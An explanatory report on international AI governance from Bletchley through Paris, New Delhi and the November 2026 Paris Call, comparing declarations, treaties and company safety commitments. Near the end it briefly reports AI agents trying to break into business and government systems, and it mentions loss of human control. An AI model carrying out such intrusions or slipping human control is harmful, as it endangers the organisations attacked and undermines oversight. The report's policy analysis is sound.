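# Why global AI governance stalled after the 2025 Paris summit, and how EU and US rules differ

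## What counts as a global agreement on AI, and what existed before Paris?

International AI governance is the effort by governments to coordinate how companies and states develop, test and use artificial intelligence. It began with broad statements of principle, such as those issued in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Governments turned to the dangers of the most advanced systems in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul (May 2024) and Paris (February 2025) followed, and the United Nations worked on its own texts. Three years after Bletchley, governments have endorsed many statements but no binding worldwide limit on AI development.

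### Why governments seek agreement

A few companies in the United States and China build most of the AI models that people use worldwide. Over a billion people use conversational AI each week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Computing power was even more concentrated, with 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI clusters located in the United States and 15% in China. The panel concluded that most UN member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

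A government in that position can keep a product out of its own market, but it cannot inspect a model while a foreign company is training it, and a ban at home does not stop a fraudster or hacker from using the same model from another country. Models with downloadable weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) are even harder to contain, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards without the developer seeing it.

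Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, says in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the power to slow AI development lies with a few companies and the governments that host them. If Dad is right, an agreement must include the United States and China to be global in any useful sense, since without them it would cover hardly any of the developers. It also needs many other states, since most of the people it affects live outside the countries that build the models.

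Before Paris, most AI initiatives involved too few countries to count as global. In its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, a United Nations advisory body sampled seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of them. Only seven countries had joined all seven. According to slides from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, these were Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, the members of the G7.

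Much of the diplomacy concerns frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. Governments agreed on this relative definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", plus some specialised systems that could do comparable harm. The definition stays current as models improve, but it gives inspectors nothing specific to measure.

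### Declarations, commitments, resolutions and treaties

News reports tend to call all of these texts "agreements". They differ in whom they bind and in what happens when somebody ignores them.

| Instrument | Who accepts it | Legal duty it creates | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The governments that endorse it | None | Criticism, at most |
| Company commitment | Individual companies | None under international law | Bad publicity, unless a national law makes the promise enforceable |
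| UN General Assembly resolution | The Assembly's 193 member states, by vote or by consensus | None over states' own policies, though the Assembly can use one to create UN bodies | Criticism, at most |
| Treaty | The states that ratify it | Yes, for those states | Other states can demand compliance, take countermeasures or, where the treaty allows, go to a court |

After signing a treaty, a state usually has to ratify it before being bound by it. Ratification is the domestic procedure, often a vote in parliament, by which the state accepts the obligations its diplomats negotiated. No world police force exists to make states comply, but other states can identify a breach as a legal wrong and respond to it as one.

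A voluntary text can also be more specific than a binding treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted the first binding international agreement on AI in May 2024, but the agreement's core duty is a general one, to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It therefore makes sense to check both whether a text binds anyone and whether it contains a promise specific enough to break.

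### From Bletchley to Seoul

Several sets of AI principles already existed when governments met at Bletchley. In addition to the OECD's, the G20 adopted one in 2019 and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted another in 2021. In October 2023 alone, the G7 welcomed a voluntary code of conduct for developers, and China's president, Xi Jinping, launched a Global AI Governance Initiative.

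The Bletchley Declaration covered a narrower subject than these and had an unusual membership. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it, among them the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. They acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular worries, and agreed that many of the risks were "inherently international in nature".

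The signatories made only modest commitments on those risks. They agreed to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them, and each develop risk-based policies, which could differ "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Apart from a plan to meet again in 2024, the commitments had no deadlines or numerical targets, and it is hard to think of a national AI policy that would clearly have violated them. The achievement was that the United States and China signed the same description of the problem.

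On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU met developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to discuss cooperation on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants, which did not include China. By then the UK had launched the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, as a minister told the UK Parliament. Four large developers agreed at the summit to open their systems to testing before release, though the UK had no law to compel them. In late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

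The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 produced separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies. The Australian government's copy of the leaders' text, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists the signatories as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. These were exactly the governments that had joined the testing discussion at Bletchley. They affirmed a shared dedication to international cooperation and dialogue.

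Ministers from 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The thresholds would define when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards, for example by helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon. The ministers left setting the thresholds for later.

The commitments companies made at Seoul came closer to a limit on development than anything else in this period. Sixteen firms accepted them at the outset. Most were American, but the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) also lists Zhipu.ai from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Mistral AI from France. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according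 to the UK government's update to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a public archive of AI policy documents. The commitments work as a sequence:

1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
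2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it can reduce them.
3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risks below those thresholds, including security for the weights of unreleased models.
4. If no safeguards can do that, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework setting all this out by the time of the Paris summit.

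Unlike the Bletchley text, a promise of this kind could plainly be broken. But each company chooses its own threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and then judges whether it has crossed it. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold had been breached, but they didn't assign anyone to do so. They also reserved the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly, so a company close to a threshold could move it and still comply with the text.

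Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's announcement and added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. That has happened only in some places. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management was still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

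### The United Nations texts of 2024

The summits were invitation-only, while the UN General Assembly is the one forum where every state has a seat. On 21 March 2024, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), without a vote. The United States proposed the resolution, and China was among the 123 countries that co-sponsored it, as DW reported in *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

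The resolution encourages member states to write domestic rules for AI, to find and reduce risks before systems go into use, and to respect human rights throughout. Much of the text concerns development and urges help for poorer countries with digital infrastructure, training and funding. It does not cover military AI. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a legal commentary, notes that the resolution creates no rules, starts no process for drafting a binding instrument and proposes no form of international governance. The resolution was adopted without a vote, which means only that no state objected strongly enough to force a count. That is weaker evidence of agreement than the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, suggested when she declared that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice".

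In July China sponsored a resolution of its own, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. It drew over 140 sponsors and American support, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Speaking to reporters, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its help but attacked a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI and computer chips. The two countries could easily back each other's resolutions, probably because neither text required either government to give anything up.

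World leaders then adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future, at a summit in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024 (Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact*). Stokel-Walker reports that all 193 member states took part in the adoption. Most of the text is about internet access, data and online safety. The last of its five objectives is about AI, and again covers only civilian uses.

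Unlike the two resolutions, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* committed member states to creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to assess risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others would meet alongside existing UN conferences. The states left the design of both to later negotiations. They promised much less on national policy, agreeing to carry out the Compact while "respecting national policies and priorities". Companies could choose whether to endorse it.

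### The first International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley signatories' promise to build a shared scientific understanding led to an international assessment of advanced AI. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to lead it and supplied the staff, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). An interim version was ready for Seoul, and the full report came out on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit.

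Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). The American nominee came from the Department of Commerce and the Chinese nominee from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The report lists 96 contributing experts, which the UK government rounds up to 100. They reviewed the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and which techniques reduce those risks. They acknowledged that they still disagreed on all three, and they recommended no policies.

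The UK government said in *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* that the report was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which makes the findings awkward to disown later. Bengio's writers, by contrast, had full discretion over their text, and no government had to accept any of it.

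The pace of AI progress was a further difficulty. The writers finished on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, that were well above those of any earlier system on several hard benchmarks. Bengio had to add a note in which he asked readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

At the start of 2025, the European Union had a binding law, the AI Act, whose obligations were due to take effect in stages. The United States had no comparable statute. It had relied on President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which gave instructions to federal agencies and required developers of powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

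## What happened at the Paris summit, and why did the US and UK not sign?

France and India co-chaired the third summit, which met at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. China, India, Japan, Canada and every member of the European Union endorsed its closing declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom did not endorse it, although both had signed the leaders' texts at Bletchley and Seoul.

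### From safety to action and investment

The UK had called its Bletchley meeting the AI Safety Summit, while France called its own the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, by Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that "action" mostly meant adopting AI. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) lists the programme's five themes as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The UK had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, whereas France brought together more than 1,000 from over 100. In Caroli's view, this made consensus much harder but helped France, which wanted to attract investors.

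French president Emmanuel Macron announced that French and foreign companies would invest €109 billion in AI in France, mainly in data centres. In a speech on the first evening, published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he said the sum matched recent American announcements, relative to the size of the two markets. He was probably referring to Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to spend about $500 billion on American data centres. Macron offered investors surplus nuclear electricity and promised simpler regulation in France and in Europe. The next day, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion programme, of which private companies and investors had pledged €150 billion.

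Severe risks had little place in the official programme. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by attendee Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how participating organisations hurriedly booked hotels around the city for presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks. The new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. From the opening address onwards, speakers called existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, science fiction. Paris was also the deadline for the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. Many had met it, according to CSIS, but on the summit stage they presented new products instead.

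### What the statement contains

The summit's main text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (11 February 2025) lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. A footnote limits the text to civilian uses of AI.

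The English version of the summit statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, sets out six priorities: wider access to AI, systems that are "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and better coordinated international governance. It contains fewer practical measures. Nine countries launched a platform to support public interest AI, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories on its effects on work. They also reaffirmed the Global Digital Compact's promise to start a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI.

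The statement covers safety in one three-sentence paragraph. The signatories agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", the statement's only use of the word "risk", and to continue work on transparency.

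The Paris text omits the Bletchley declaration's warning of catastrophic harm and its worries about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also omits the "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" that the Bletchley signatories had raised, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. That phrase refers to systems that might not do what people want. The Paris text does not mention frontier models either.

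It also leaves out the International AI Safety Report and the shared risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. The thresholds are the more serious omission because they were the only unfinished work from the earlier summits that could have led governments towards a limit on development.

### The American refusal

The US government gave no official reason for refusing to sign, according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, and the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. The evidence for its reasons therefore comes from Vice President JD Vance's speech and press reports about the negotiations.

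Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He made four points:

1. The administration would keep American AI technology the "gold standard" worldwide and make the US the partner of choice for other countries.
2. "Excessive regulation" could destroy a promising industry in its early days.
3. AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and the US would not let anyone turn American AI into a tool for censorship.
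4. AI policy should favour workers and create jobs.

Vance argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead. He attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and its GDPR, which protects personal data. He also said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He was dismissive about safety, saying that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He was open to international rules, provided they fostered AI instead of strangling it.

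Vance's speech does not fully explain the US refusal to sign, because the statement would not have regulated any American company. One of its priorities, "making innovation in AI thrive", was consistent with Vance's own position. Caroli points out that Vance and Macron agreed on playing down risk and emphasizing investment.

According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary, The Times reported on the first day of the summit that the US had insisted on a text that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Torchio lists the same three objections. Caroli adds that the Americans reportedly disliked the language on inclusivity and diversity.

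The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is the draft that officials sent to EU governments on 7 February. The signatories adopted it almost word for word. The draft already said nothing about existential risk, so that can't have been what kept the US from signing. Both versions mention the environment, the UN, gender equality and linguistic diversity, and the title includes "inclusive" and "sustainable". The US most likely refused because the administration objected to this vocabulary and to a larger role for the UN. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, a source close to the organisers told reporters that the refusal was expected.

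### The British refusal

The British government did give reasons for not signing, and they were close to the opposite of the reported American ones. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports a spokesperson saying that the government agreed with much of the text but felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". Downing Street also said that the declaration did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). Five months later a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated the points about governance and national security in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

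Not everyone believed this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, suggested in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that ministers might be trying to stay on good terms with Trump and American investors. *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, also points to trade, since the new Labour government was trying to repair relations with the EU while positioning itself to benefit from Trump's trade policy. Downing Street denied any link, saying "This isn't about the US".

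Some evidence supports the official account. The Paris text doesn't cover cyberattacks or weapons, and days after the summit the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK also signed a separate summit agreement on sustainability, so it evidently didn't share the American dislike of environmental language. A British government source cited by PYMNTS complained of specific wording that the UK had been unable to change.

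The UK had, though, already signed the Seoul Declaration, which was no clearer about global governance, and signing in Paris would not have prevented British ministers from asking for more at the next summit. The UK's objections were probably sincere, but it seems unlikely to have acted on them alone, against the host and every EU member, if the United States had been willing to sign.

### Critics and defenders

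Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and in a statement quoted by CGTN he asked for "greater focus and urgency" given the pace of the technology. Others also saw a missed opportunity, but for different reasons. The Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats but still thought global governance had lost out. The Tech Policy Press article, which describes such threats as far-fetched, presents the US and UK decision not to sign as a loss, because their signatures would have helped to shift attention further away from those threats.

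The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the text too vague. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that the statement failed to build on earlier safety commitments and offered no tools for holding companies to account. The fact-checking charity Full Fact instead criticised the UK government. Its head of AI said in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the refusal risked undercutting Britain's "hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI.

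Despite its wider agenda, the summit mostly did not please people who worry more about bias, disinformation and automated decisions than about catastrophe. Ó hÉigeartaigh found that speakers in Paris were notably quiet about current harms too.

The French government argued in its defence that AI governance had to include countries that do not build AI. Before the summit, Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy, said in French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy* that governments had to do everything they could both to reduce the risks and to help AI develop well. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, made the case more fully to French legislators on 18 March, in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025). She said that such a powerful technology could not be left to a few large companies and had to benefit countries without any AI firms. She mainly cited Current AI, a public-private foundation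 with an initial €400 million for open and public interest projects, and a new coalition for sustainable AI. She called Paris a first step and hoped to win the UK over.

Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, argued similarly in Computer Weekly that funded institutions matter far more than a communiqué. This is a fair answer to the criticism that Paris produced only words. There is also a strong case for inviting many countries, since 118 had joined none of the main AI initiatives outside the UN. But France could have invited them and still given severe risks a proper place on the programme, and neither Chappaz nor Bracken explained why it did not.

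### Was Paris a turning point?

Some supporters of Vance's speech saw the summit as a turning point. The free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* credits him with having "reset the global dialogue" on AI policy. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* also calls the summit a turning point, but attributes this to France and the EU's own move from strict rules towards investment. Ó hÉigeartaigh says the summit "revealed deep fractures", which suggests that they already existed.

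The dates support Ó hÉigeartaigh. At Seoul, nine months earlier, Biden was president and the US joined ten other signatories in planning a network of AI safety institutes. The Hill's *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit* recounts that Trump revoked Biden's AI order and quickly signed his own against policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation". He had also begun to withdraw the country from the Paris climate agreement. Days before the summit, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the institute's technical experts would not attend, although the US still chaired the international network. All of this happened before Vance spoke. The change of agenda came from France, which had renamed the summit and widened its scope as host.

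The declaration that the US and UK refused to sign would not have been binding even with their signatures. *Trump, DeepSeek in focus as nations gather at Paris AI summit* (Cyprus Mail, 2025), a Reuters story from the week before the summit, described the planned text as a non-binding communiqué of principles. The declaration set no deadlines and no limits on any model, so China gave up nothing by signing it.

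The summit itself did some damage. Bletchley and Seoul had given governments and companies a regular occasion to discuss severe risks, with work due at each meeting. In Paris, France dropped the unfinished work on thresholds and moved the discussion of severe risks out of the main hall. According to CSIS, some European officials were so disappointed with the results that they considered asking for an end to the summits.

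It is harder to say whether a narrower agenda would have persuaded the US to sign. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks talks confined to the security risks of the most advanced models would threaten Washington less, because they would not require rules for the whole economy. Much of the language the US reportedly disliked came with the broader French agenda. But the US also reportedly wanted no mention of existential risk, and Vance had no patience for any talk of safety. The UK would probably have signed a text like Bletchley's, but the US might well have refused anyway.

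A US signature in Paris would also have been a poor guide to US policy. The US endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, but the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of the chief US delegate's remarks there.

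## What have governments agreed at summits since Paris?

Governments have signed several more joint texts on AI since February 2025, all of them voluntary. The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. That declaration contains almost nothing on severe risks. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 2026, deals with those risks directly, but neither the United States nor China signed it.

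### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the fourth summit in the series, and the first in the global South, from 16 to 21 February 2026. India admitted 300,000 people, compared with 100 at Bletchley, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by researchers who attended. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, describes an event that was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. The summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, and China was nearly absent.

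The declaration has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called "chakras". The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) attaches at least one voluntary project to each.

| Pillar | Voluntary project |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on wider access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | A platform for copying successful uses of AI in other regions |
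| Secure and trusted AI | A shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note |
| Science | A network of research institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

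The short declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Its signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" the projects, without promising to join or fund them. It never uses the words "risk", "safety" or "governance". The closest it comes to these subjects is a paragraph on the importance of "security in AI systems", industry-led voluntary measures and "appropriate policy frameworks".

Negotiators had settled the declaration's voluntary language before the New Delhi summit opened. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials circulated on 10 February, is almost identical to the final version.

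Companies also made new promises, which were again much weaker than those from Seoul. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes two "Frontier AI Impact Commitments", under which companies would help produce evidence on how people use AI at work and help build tests of how well models perform in under-represented languages. Both are useful, but neither concerns dangerous capabilities, and Perrigo found no overt mention of the earlier summits' work on risk. At the same summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told delegates that the world might be only a couple of years from early forms of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

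JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports Amnesty International's complaint that voluntary pledges and industry standards cannot replace enforceable rules. Amnesty was concerned about predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions, so the declaration disappointed people worried about present harms as well as those worried about future ones.

### How many countries signed

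Published counts of the declaration's endorsers range from 86 to 92 because some include international organisations and because countries kept joining. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries and two organisations had endorsed the declaration when India released it on 21 February. The two organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency.

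Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the declaration over the next few days. India's technology ministry then announced a total of 91 countries and international organisations, as reported in Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Global Government Forum counts 89 countries and the EU, which is the same total without IFAD. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

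The Ministry of External Affairs has the longest list, with 90 countries and both organisations. The additional country is Colombia. The list includes Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine, which suggests that the declaration required little of anyone.

### Why the United States signed

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. The day before India released the declaration, he told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that AI governance "must be local", because bureaucracies and centralised control would hold back adoption. He also criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance for keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear".

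Kratsios wanted regulation specific to each sector or use, and he called policy frameworks that safeguard the public interest "necessary" to earn people's trust. He objected to rules or institutions above the national level. The New Delhi declaration creates neither, and its signatories agreed to work together "while respecting national sovereignty", so signing it was consistent with his speech.

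The declaration also omits most of what the administration reportedly disliked in Paris. It does not mention the United Nations, inclusivity or diversity. It covers AI's demand for energy and natural resources, but as a matter of efficiency and affordability.

The United States also had a commercial reason to sign. Much of the declaration is about spreading AI to countries that have little of it, which helped Kratsios, who had come to sell them American technology. He said that over three quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. He announced new export financing, a scheme to combine other countries' AI companies with American systems, and a technology corps within the Peace Corps to help developing countries use AI.

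Brookings concludes that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. That seems right, but the US signature is weak evidence that Washington wants to cooperate on safety. Kratsios warned other countries against joining "purely symbolic" international efforts, and that description seems to fit the text his government was about to endorse.

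The British signature is more puzzling, because the UK had refused to sign in Paris, saying the text was too weak on global governance and national security. The New Delhi text has nothing on global governance and only a general paragraph on the security of AI systems. This makes the UK's official explanation for Paris less convincing. The obvious difference is that the United States, which had also refused in Paris, signed in New Delhi.

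Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Perrigo that such meetings achieve little because countries without frontier AI developers have no leverage to force a global conversation.

### The G7 and the Hiroshima process

The G7, a much smaller group, had already agreed on something more specific than the New Delhi text. Its members began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023, which produced the voluntary code of conduct for developers that preceded Bletchley. The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code on 7 February 2025, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from CAIDP, a research centre on AI policy. Participating companies publish reports on how they manage the risks of their systems, and the OECD invites them to update these every year.

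In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a shorter version designed to attract small and medium-sized firms. The G7's digital ministers commended the revised framework in a statement reproduced by the G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto. The G7 leaders met less than three weeks later, from 15 to 17 June, in Évian, France, but their texts did not mention the process (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

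The process continues through the ministers and the OECD, but the omission suggests that the leaders gave it a low priority. Their most detailed AI commitments at Évian concerned children. They called for age-appropriate systems, coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and compatible rules across advanced economies. They also discussed supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

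The summit's format may have mattered more than its texts. France invited the heads of AI companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI, to a working lunch with the leaders. An analysis published by the G7 Research Group (2026) finds that digital commitments made up a smaller share of the total than the 47% they reached at the 2025 summit in Canada, but argues that their substance compensated for this.

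France also divided the results into nine declarations so that guest countries such as India, Brazil and Kenya could choose which to support, according to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026). This makes signatures easier to collect, but it also lets each government skip any declaration that would burden it.

### The network of AI safety institutes

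Technical cooperation has continued with less publicity. The network of AI safety institutes that governments planned at Seoul began work in November 2024, without China as a founding member.

By July 2025 the members had run three joint testing exercises. In the first, several institutes tested the same Meta model, Llama 3.1, to compare their methods. Later exercises covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and models working in a range of languages. The work is slow but necessary because a shared limit on dangerous capabilities would mean little if two institutes could test the same model and get different results. But the exercises were about how to test, and they gave no institute any power to delay a release. The first used a model that anyone could already download.

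The American and British institutes and the network have all dropped the word "safety" from their names. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names fit the American preference for talking about standards and innovation. Brookings reports that the American institute has stayed in the network, which the new names may have made easier.

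### The Paris Call

By late 2026, governments were again discussing severe AI risks. AI agents had tried to break into business and government systems, sometimes successfully (Scott, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). On 21 September, leaders from over 20 countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems. France was not among them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

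Macron then held his own meeting at the Élysée on 9 November with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, quotes him warning of "real risks to our collective security". At his Paris summit 21 months earlier, speakers had dismissed existential risk as science fiction.

The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil society organisations also signed. The declaration remained open, and a day later the Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also listed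 Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch copy lists nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI.

The signatories named dangers that the previous two summits had left out, including the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Their main promises were these:

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format.
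- Developers will disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models.
- Developers will put in place ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
- Governments will offer confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without retaliation.

The promise about shutdown is the most concrete, and it covers a stage that outsiders rarely see. It is weaker in one respect than what companies accepted at Seoul, where each agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own threshold. The Paris Call requires a company to be able to stop a model but doesn't specify when it must do so.

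Other promises have large loopholes. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep doing what it already does. All signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which adds little in countries without such standards. On serious incidents, signatories "recognize the value" of sharing information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

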